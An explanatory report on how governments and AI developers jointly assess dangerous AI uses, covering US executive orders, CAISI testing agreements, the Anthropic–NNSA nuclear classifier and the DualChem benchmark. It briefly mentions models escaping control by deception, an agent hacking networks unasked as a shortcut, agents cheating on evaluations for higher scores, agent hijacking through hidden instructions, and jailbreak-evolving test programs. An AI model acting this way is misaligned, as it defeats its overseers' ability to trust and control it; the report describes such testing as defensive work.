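# How governments and AI companies jointly assess dangerous uses of AI, and who sets the agenda

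## What does it mean to assess dangerous uses of AI, and where does the agenda come in?

Governments and private companies work together to find out which uses of artificial intelligence threaten security and society. A few companies, known as frontier developers, build and hold the most capable general-purpose AI models and employ most of the people who understand them. Governments have legal authority and secret intelligence about who might want to do harm. Since 2023 the two sides have cooperated under mostly voluntary arrangements, which in the United States have changed with each administration.

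A dangerous use of AI is one that could cause serious harm to security or society, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a weapon. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, contains one of the most explicit official lists of such uses. It covered large models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and it gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws against many targets; and escaping human control through deception.

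Using a model for help with weapons or hacking is misuse, because a person intends the harm and the model makes it easier. In a loss of control, the model acts against its operators' wishes, and there may be nobody who intended any harm. Testers study misuse by finding out what help a malicious person could get from a model, but to study loss of control they have to observe what the model does when its operators have asked for something else. Both can involve the same skill, since a model that can break into a network for a criminal can also do so unasked, as a shortcut to finishing an ordinary task.

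### Six steps, and a choice at each

An assessment runs through six steps, and Biden's order shows what each looks like in practice.

1. Choose the hazard. The order also dealt with discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, but the test reports it demanded from developers concerned security dangers.
2. Write the threat model, a description of who might do harm, by what steps, and where AI would help them. For biological weapons the order specified "non-state actors", which leaves out a government's own weapons scientists.
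3. Design the test. The order relied on red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and look for ways to make a model misbehave. Another design measures uplift: how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than without it.
4. Set the threshold. The order used computing power as a stand-in for danger. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences, a bar a thousand times lower.
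5. Judge the result. Someone has to decide whether the evidence crosses the line and whether safeguards count in the model's favour. Under the order a model could qualify as dangerous even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.
6. Decide who hears of the result and what follows. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department, but the order did not make a model's release depend on what they reported.

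People set the agenda at every step of an assessment, by choosing which hazards to examine, how to measure them and what result counts as alarming. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, cites researchers who call the notion of risk "a design decision as much as any other". In the state reports, for example, committees narrowed the problem of algorithmic bias to a requirement for model risk assessments, and the option of slowing or refusing AI hardly came up.

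Leaving a step of the assessment undefined is also a choice, because someone else then defines it. The European Union's AI Act does not specify what counts as adequate risk mitigation, and *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) argues that this omission gives power to the companies being regulated. In the United States, President Donald Trump's June 2026 order on AI security left the threshold for hacking ability to a classified process, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, so an intelligence agency sets it.

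### An invented example

Suppose a company has built a model that is good at finding software flaws and wants to know whether the model is safe to release. The hazard is an attack on a hospital's computer network. The threat model is a criminal with ordinary computer skills who wants a ransom. The criminal has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, get into the network and lock the patient records. The model would help with the first two steps.

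For the test, 40 volunteers with ordinary computer skills spend two days attacking a copy of a hospital network. Twenty have the model and 20 have only a search engine. The company and a government office agree beforehand to treat the model as dangerous if it raises the success rate by at least 25 percentage points. Three volunteers with the model break in (15%), compared with one without it (5%). The rise of ten points is below the threshold, so the model passes. The company informs the government office and goes ahead with the release.

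If the two sides had instead agreed to raise the alarm when the model at least doubles the success rate, the same results would have led to the opposite verdict, because the rate tripled. Neither rule is always stricter. Doubling the rate takes only five more percentage points when 5% of people succeed unaided, but 40 more when 40% do. So anyone who can guess the unaided rate in advance can guess which rule is more likely to allow release.

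The judging step also leaves room for choice. Only four volunteers succeeded. Even if the model made no difference, there would be about a three in ten chance that at least three of the four were in the group that had it. A careful assessor would call the trial inconclusive, and the verdict would depend on whether the rules treat an inconclusive trial as a pass or as a reason to wait.

The other four steps can also change the outcome, as these equally invented variations show.

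| Step | A different choice | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model breaking into networks unasked, against its operators' wishes | The volunteers' results are no evidence either way, and the model has no verdict |
| Threat model | A trained team working for a foreign state | The testers recruit professionals, who break in far more often with the model than without it: alarm |
| Test | Two weeks for the volunteers instead of two days | Nine of 20 succeed with the model and two of 20 without it, a rise of 35 points: alarm |
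| Who hears of it | The company also warns the makers of the hospital software, and waits | The model still passes, but the makers repair the flaws before criminals can use it |

The testers could do their work without error in each of these versions. Readers who see only the verdict, and not the choices behind it, know little about what it covers.

### Information asymmetry and capture

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows much more about the matter than the other. In AI it runs both ways, since intelligence agencies know things about attackers that companies do not. But the developers' advantage is large and affects nearly every step. The Commerce Department explained in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that the government needed to know how many US companies were developing powerful models or planned to. Without that information, the department is poorly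 placed to say which tests developers should run. Closing the gap takes the companies' cooperation. *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* points out that industry and government have to agree on what developers hand over, from training methods to reports of stolen models.

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) credits the formal theory to the economist George Stigler, who published it in 1971. A rule may be worth a lot to a few firms and very little to any one citizen, so the firms work hard to shape it while most citizens do not. Stigler therefore thought capture was the normal outcome. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists routes to capture that do not involve bribery: superior expertise, the "revolving door" through which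 staff move between regulator and industry, and the power to set the agenda. AI closely fits the conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* says make capture more likely: technology moves fast, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

All this gives reason to expect capture but doesn't show that it has happened. Some observations also suggest it. *Regulating AI* found that industry voices carried disproportionate weight in the state committees, though those committees wrote general AI policy and did not test models. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that regulators overlook addiction and the loss of human skills, says current AI safety priorities rest on corporate-led initiatives and technical research. Even so, a priority that suits the companies may also be right for the public. For example, hardly anyone outside the industry objects to testing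 whether a model helps people make a biological weapon.

Others besides AI companies have a stake in the agenda. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would have its own incentives, and that many established groups whose income AI threatens, including universities, lawyers, banks and media companies, could pressure it. Public alarm can also distort priorities. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to argue that politically prominent risks attract overreaction while others are neglected.

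A government can also distort an assessment for its own ends. It might scrutinise a rival country's models more closely than its own, play down a result that embarrasses a favoured company, or use a security hazard as a pretext for controlling speech. US officials and their critics have accused each other of this kind of distortion. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. By autumn 2026 Lutnick's own administration was under similar suspicion. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House from CAISSI, the Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) quoted two former officials who said that the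 centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, in which case the political pressure would also be a form of industry capture. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

### The American arrangements up to June 2025

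The US government began by asking AI companies for promises. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), announced on 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for biological and cyber dangers and for wider effects on society. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run a copy.

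The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) observed that many AI developers already practised red-teaming. The companies also had some say in the subjects. After Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met four of their chief executives in May 2023, the White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity threats at the companies' request. This does not show that industry put hacking on the list, since security officials had good reason to want it there. It is unclear whether the commitments still stand. The White House announced no penalty for breaking them, and in September 2026 the heads of six AI companies signed a new voluntary pact, the Accord, with Trump.

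Biden's order of 30 October 2023 made it compulsory for developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-teaming. The order invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from companies. Congress passed the act for the Korean War, and later presidents have used it for purposes as varied as missile production and deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

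The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory, was to write guidance on how to test. Until it did, companies had to report whatever tests they had run on a few subjects: biological weapons, software flaws and the means to exploit them, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The government thus chose the hazards but left the choice of tests to the companies. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described the same split, with agreed categories of tests but no common standard for them.

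The Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed quarterly reports, which it would keep confidential. There is no sign that it finalized the proposal. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for demanding test reports.

The third arrangement has lasted longest. The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 (NBC News, *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*) and housed it in NIST. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include the other frontier developers.

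On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made it the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples did not include escape from human control, which Biden's order had named, though the statement did mention covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. It also told the centre to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and to help secure US dominance of international AI standards, tasks that have little to do with finding dangers.

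Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relayed the view that the core mission was continuing under a new name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported more attention to the commercial potential of AI, alongside continued work on safety and vulnerabilities. Testing continued. By 2026, the trade publication MeriTalk reported, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

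## What does each side contribute, and how do they test a model together?

Without the developer's help, an official who wanted to examine a new AI model would have to wait for its release and use the same product as everyone else. The model would refuse many dangerous requests, so the official would learn how reliably it refuses but not what it could do if it didn't refuse. Even trying to bypass the refusals could breach the developer's terms of service.

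A company working alone, by contrast, can question its model freely, but on some subjects its staff cannot tell whether the answers would bring anyone closer to a weapon. Many of the people who could tell them work for governments, under secrecy rules that forbid them to explain.

### What each side holds

The most important thing a company can offer is the unreleased model, because a test after release may come too late to prevent the first misuse. It can also supply versions without the safeguards in its commercial models, which are trained to refuse harmful requests and surrounded with filters. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, nobody else can remove those safeguards. Governments don't need this help when a developer publishes its model weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's technology and published the results, according to Axios' *U.S.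 ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

Companies also hold records of their customers' prompts and the models' outputs. These are the best evidence of what people try to do with AI, but privacy obligations limit how much a company can share. The engineers who built the system can explain to outside testers how its parts fit together, which saves weeks of guessing, and can fix a flaw once somebody finds it.

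Officials may know from secret intelligence which groups are seeking a particular weapon and where they keep getting stuck, which are details a realistic threat model needs. Government laboratories also employ people who have designed nuclear weapons or studied chemical and biological ones. Governments also have legal powers that companies lack. A company that catches a criminal using its model can close the account, but it cannot make an arrest or demand a rival's test results.

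Some of the expertise comes from third parties. A presentation by NIST (2026) listed agreements with the AI testing group METR, the policy research organisation RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several universities. Some of these partners give CAISI access to private benchmarks, which are standardised tests whose questions have never been on the internet. A model cannot have trained on those questions, so a good score is more likely to reflect real ability.

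Supporters of cooperation argue that governments and companies have complementary strengths. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the secrecy around nuclear weapons makes their risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone, and that partnerships with government make models safer for all users. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, said in May 2026 that working with more companies would help the centre expand its work "in the public interest at a critical moment". Britain's AI Security Institute says it works with developers to help governments understand the risks and to make the companies' systems more secure.

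All these advocates belong to organisations that take part, so they have reason to praise the arrangement. But their basic point does not depend on their word, because outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself, and companies cannot look up secret weapons data. This makes a strong case for cooperation, but a weaker one for its current terms, since a law could also require companies to hand over their models.

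### A CAISI test from agreement to feedback

A test begins with a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do together, such as those the US institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Under these agreements, the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

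CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI follow the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 policy programme. NIST did not explain what the renegotiation had changed, but the Action Plan gives some idea of the new priorities. Under the plan, NIST is to maintain national security tests and study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points.

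Next, the company gives the testers access. NIST's presentation describes this as "privileged access" before and after deployment, with a waiver of the terms of service. The waiver lets testers jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards) without breaking their contract with the developer.

Developers often go further and provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a finished product gives no useful help with a nerve agent, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and refuse. In the second case, the danger returns as soon as somebody finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. Testing a version with weaker or no safeguards helps distinguish the two cases and shows what such a person would gain. Testers also have to attack the protected version to learn how hard its safeguards are to beat. A company can fairly object if somebody presents the result of the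 first test as the danger of its actual product.

CAISI runs automated tests of a model's general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. For national security, it assesses whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. It also tests agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as e-mail and a web browser. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a document it will read. To study this safely, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic AI-written files.

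A fixed list of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt when an attack fails. CAISI therefore built a program that starts with some attacks, keeps those that work best, alters them and tries again. The program measures how much effort it takes to break a model, which is more useful to a buyer or an official than knowing whether the model resisted a list of old attacks. Models can also make a test unreliable by cheating, and CAISI's researchers have published work on how AI agents do this on standardised evaluations to get higher scores.

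Some questions can be tested only by people with security clearances. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use secret material they could not show to the company's ordinary staff. Experts from other agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which is separate from the White House task force formed in October 2026.

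The US AI Safety Institute set up TRAINS in November 2024 and chaired it from the start. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were these:

- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency, which since June 2026 has also had the job of deciding which models count as covered frontier models;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
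- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

More than ten agencies were taking part in TRAINS by May 2026. They jointly develop test methods, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. TRAINS also passes findings to other parts of the national security community. Without such a group, each agency might have to negotiate with each company separately, and a small measurement office would have to judge weapons questions that its staff know little about. The arrangement also gives security agencies a regular place in the testing. No agency concerned with consumers, workers or civil rights appears among the founding members.

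Finally, the testers tell the company what they found. The memoranda provide for confidential sharing of results, so that the developer can improve its safeguards and both sides can improve the tests. According to a 2025 CyberScoop report, OpenAI said its work with CAISI had revealed two previously unknown vulnerabilities in its systems. A sophisticated attacker could have used them to bypass the company's protections and take remote control of the computer systems that an OpenAI agent could reach. This is good evidence that outside testers can find serious flaws that a capable company has missed, but it comes from the company, and companies have less reason to publicise findings they have not fixed.

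By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total shows that testing had become routine but gives little indication of how thorough it was. A single evaluation might be an afternoon of automated questions or a month of work by weapons experts, and NIST did not break the total down. NIST also did not say how often a result had led a company to change or delay a model.

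### What the public knows of the terms, and whether a company can say no

NIST's announcements and presentation give only an outline of the agreements. Some of the most important points are missing from it.

| Question | What NIST has described |
|---|---|
| When do testers get the model? | Before and after release; no minimum number of days |
| Which version do they get? | Frequently one with reduced or removed safeguards; no stated right to it |
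| Who may take part? | CAISI and evaluators from across government |
| Who picks the tests? | National security is the focus; no stated procedure for a disagreement |
| What happens to the results? | The two sides share them confidentially |
| What must the company do about them? | Nothing compulsory: NIST speaks of "voluntary product improvements" |

The length of access matters a great deal. In the invented hospital trial, volunteers with two weeks did far better than volunteers with two days. A real tester who gets a model shortly before its launch is also short of time. A company that controls the release date can therefore shorten the test without refusing the testers anything.

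A company may decline to sign. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had no announced agreement of this kind until May 2026, almost two years after Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta made the White House commitments of 2023, but neither appears in the May 2026 announcement. A company that has signed can still release a model unchanged despite CAISI's advice. The published outline does not give CAISI the power to block or delay a release, or to fine a company that ignores a warning.

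Companies still have reasons to listen to official advice. A developer that released a model against that advice would look very bad if somebody then used the model for an attack, and it might lose government contracts. It might also prompt compulsory rules, which most developers want to avoid or at least shape. Axios noted that reports had appeared the day before the May announcement that the administration was considering a system of government clearance for new models. These pressures are strongest on companies with a reputation to protect and weakest on those desperate to catch up with their rivals.

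Later American arrangements have also been voluntary. In August 2026 the White House finalised a separate testing framework, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had disclosed neither the text nor the measures. Stan (2026) explained in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies behind the Accord have since made voluntary pledges to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

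### A detector for nuclear weapons questions

Pre-release tests estimate what people could do with a model. Companies and governments have also worked together to detect misuse as it happens. The best-documented American case is a tool that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The tool, called a classifier, scans conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and separates worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

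The partnership began in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment and then drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. They wrote the list so that it was not too secret to share with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build the classifier.

Checking the classifier was harder, because NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic's staff therefore used examples from NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial test prompts (the figure is from FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). They ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

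In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) and other news reports rounded to 96%.

That figure depends heavily on the mixture of prompts. If every error was a missed weapons prompt, the 5.2% of weapons prompts that the classifier missed made up 3.8% of all prompts, so weapons prompts were about 73% of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). They are a tiny fraction of real use, where the rate at which the classifier flags harmless conversations matters most. The test measures that rate less well, because only about 80 of its 300 prompts would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would have a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80, but it would raise about 2,000 false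 alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, it found some false alarms. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, gave enough context to clear them. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the tool worked well in practice, but gave no error rates for real use. The invented test prompts were also either clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so they don't show how well the classifier would catch a careful spy trying to sound like a student.

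In this project NNSA decided what counts as suspicious, and Anthropic decided how to build the detector and how many conversations it would read. This split seems sensible, given what each side knows. Outsiders cannot easily check it, because publishing the list of warning signs would teach people how to avoid them. The government also had an interest besides preventing misuse. According to Axios, it and Anthropic had been working for over a year on ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings, which would make the government a customer as well as an examiner.

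Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, so that other developers could build similar detectors with NNSA, though they are not required to.

### DualChem, a chemistry test by Scale AI and CAISSI

Scale AI, a company that builds AI testing tools for businesses and governments, signed a research agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The agreement's first product, a benchmark called DualChem, appeared in October 2026, after the institute had become CAISSI. It contains 600 questions about laboratory chemistry that involve "dual-use" knowledge, which can serve good or bad ends. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so the same one could come from a student trying to rescue a failed experiment or from a poisoner.

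Max Fenkell, Scale's policy head, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the company had asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and officials picked chemistry. Government experts also helped decide the scope and the categories of question. Chemists then wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Scale tested more than 30 models and kept the data private so that developers could not train their models on the answers.

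*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best about 67%. To measure uplift, Scale also tested people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry, who scored about 32% on dual-use tasks by themselves and about 48% with a model's help. The second score is about what an average model gets alone, so these people may have mostly passed on what the model told them. Scale's announcement does not propose a threshold for how much uplift would be alarming. Even someone who can answer the questions correctly would also need materials, equipment and practical skill to make a poison in a laboratory.

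The models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also agreed only weakly with those of human experts. Scale infers that refusals alone may not be enough to prevent misuse. That is reasonable, but a high rate of answers is not in itself a failure. Most people who ask an ambiguous chemistry question presumably have an honest reason, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to chemists. The weak agreement with experts is more worrying because it suggests that the models cannot yet identify which of these questions deserve a refusal.

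Here the government chose the hazard and a company designed most of the test. Fenkell says the government must interpret the results and make the policy, and that Scale could build similar tests in any field officials care about. Scale would benefit from such orders. Officials who increasingly buy their tests from contractors might also lose the ability to judge whether the tests are good.

In November 2026, CAISSI published a draft of its own advice on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027, and AI companies have the staff and the motive to send detailed comments.

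### Companies' own reports of misuse

Tests and benchmarks deal with what might happen, so governments and the public rely largely on the companies to learn how models have already been misused. The companies can search their usage records for signs of crime. ITPro reported that OpenAI has described criminals' attempts to automate malware campaigns with its models and has banned accounts for suspicious activity. In November 2025 Anthropic published a longer account of a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities.

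Such reports can correct a threat model in ways that laboratory trials cannot. If real criminals mostly use AI to write convincing e-mails, a test of whether it can invent a new kind of virus may be measuring the wrong risk. Other companies and possible victims can also act on a report at once.

The reports are a poor measure of how common misuse is because they cover only what a company noticed and chose to publish. People who run a published model on their own computers leave no records with the developer. A rise in reported cases might mean more misuse, better detection or a new policy on publishing. The company that investigates also sells the product, and outsiders rarely see enough of the evidence to check its account.

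In October 2026 the White House task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reports to officials could fill some of these gaps if the government had enough staff to compare cases across companies.

### The British institute

The American company Anthropic gave the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for testing before the model's launch in June 2024. At that point, the US institute had not yet signed its first agreements with AI companies. MeriTalk reported that the British testers shared their results with the US institute under a partnership the two institutes had formed that April.

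The most detailed public description of such access also concerns Britain. In September 2025 OpenAI listed what it had given the institute for a study of its safeguards against biological misuse:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public;
- "helpful-only" models, with certain guardrails removed;
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger;
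- the option of switching off some protections during a test.

The last two items make testing much faster. A commercial system has several layers of defence, and a tester who attacks them all at once may learn only that something stopped the attack. By switching off one layer at a time, testers can find out which layers stop attacks and which would fail alone. The monitor's written reasoning can then help them see why it let a dangerous request through. OpenAI ran this as a continuing collaboration rather than tying it to a single launch, which eases the problem of short deadlines. The institute's team combined specialists in attacking AI systems with specialists in biological security.

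Britain has put more people and money into this work than the United States. The British institute reported having more than 100 technical staff by 2025, and CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of the institute's, according to ABC News. A larger permanent staff can design its own tests and depends less on developers to explain what a result means.

Britain's legal footing for testing is no firmer than America's. The institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began work without any statutory power to demand a model and has relied on developers' consent. Most of the leading developers are also foreign, so their own government can interfere. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Straits Times article, cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models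 before release. By 11 October 2026 the administration had dropped the request, so American companies could again share unreleased models with the institute without going against their government's wishes.

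## Who decides which models are dangerous enough to examine?

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and NIST has published no rule for choosing the models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a separate procedure. The procedure covers only hacking ability and gives the central decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its model Claude Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws.

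### What the order sets up

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* provides for a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary programme that depends on its results. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop the benchmark. Such a benchmark might count how many flaws a model finds in a set of programs, or measure how far it gets into a practice network. The government has not disclosed what this one measures.

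The agencies also had to set the benchmark result at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The agencies had to consult NIST while developing the benchmark, but NIST is not listed among those the director consults, even though NIST's CAISI has experience of testing.

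The wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. Read strictly, the sentence refers only to the threshold. But Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, and most other commentators take it to mean that the director also decides whether each model meets the threshold.

Under the voluntary programme, which follows the benchmarking, developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. A partner such as a bank or a power company can then use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers have an equally capable one.

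In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to partners, which may be earlier than its public release. News reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company plans to give a covered model to its partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, two months before the public.

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws by 2 July, in consultation with the NSA and CISA and with volunteers from the AI industry and critical infrastructure. If several companies use powerful models to scan the same widely used program, its maintainers may get hundreds of overlapping reports, some of them wrong. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the scanning, check which flaws are real and decide which repairs should go out first, so its members have some influence over whose software is made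 safe soonest.

It is less clear how well the clearinghouse can do this. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the next year's budget, and that a government store of sensitive model details and threat data could attract attackers. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned companies that courts might later order the disclosure of what they had shared.

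The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance clearance of new models. The legal site Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licence without a law authorising it. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's verdict cannot appeal under the order.

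| Decision | Who decides under the order |
|---|---|
| Where to set the threshold | The agency: the NSA's director, after consulting other officials |
| Whether to assess a particular model | Either: a developer can ask, and the NSA need not wait for a request |
| Whether a model is covered | The agency |
| Whether the developer hears the result | The agency, which shares assessments "as appropriate" |
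| The terms of the voluntary framework | Both: officials design it with developers |
| Whether the government gets early access | The company |
| How long the government has the model | Both, up to 30 days |
| Which partners get the model early | Both |
| Whether to take part in the clearinghouse | The company |
| Whether and when to release the model | The company |

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, described the most unusual feature of this division in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." In practice, developers have more control than that suggests. The NSA, like CAISI, depends on them for access to unreleased models, so a developer that stays out of every testing programme could avoid the label until it releases its model.

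### From 90 days to 30

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plan the week before. Some officials already wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block their release, so the lack of that power does not look like a late concession to industry.

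The length of the government's access was cut late, from 90 days in the earlier draft to 30 in the signed order. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May and had invited technology executives to the Oval Office, but the White House cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. According to Tillipman, phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and from other technology leaders reportedly led to the cancellation. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed the 30-day version twelve days after the cancelled ceremony.

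People who followed the drafting disagreed about who had won. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, includes the opposite view, that Sacks's side had lost because the signed order was almost the same as the leaked draft except for the number of days.

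The number of days matters more than the second view implies. In the example above, a 90-day period counted back from the same date would start on 3 June. A company may not have finished its model three months before its partners are due to get it, and would then have to submit an early version or postpone the launch. A 30-day period fits more easily into a launch schedule, but it gives testers only a third of the time.

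This is fairly good evidence that people from the technology industry helped change one term of the government's testing programme, but nothing public shows that the callers also influenced the benchmark or the threshold. It is also hard to separate the effect of the calls from that of Trump's own worry about China, since both were reasons for a shorter review. A fuller record exists, including a draft of the order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony, which the government has listed but refused to release.

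### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete, but did not say when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, White House staff went through the finished version with employees of invited companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia among the companies that would know the details.

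The government published none of it. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, but it does not classify the framework, and the official implied in August that the document was unclassified. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September the White House science office gave the group 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

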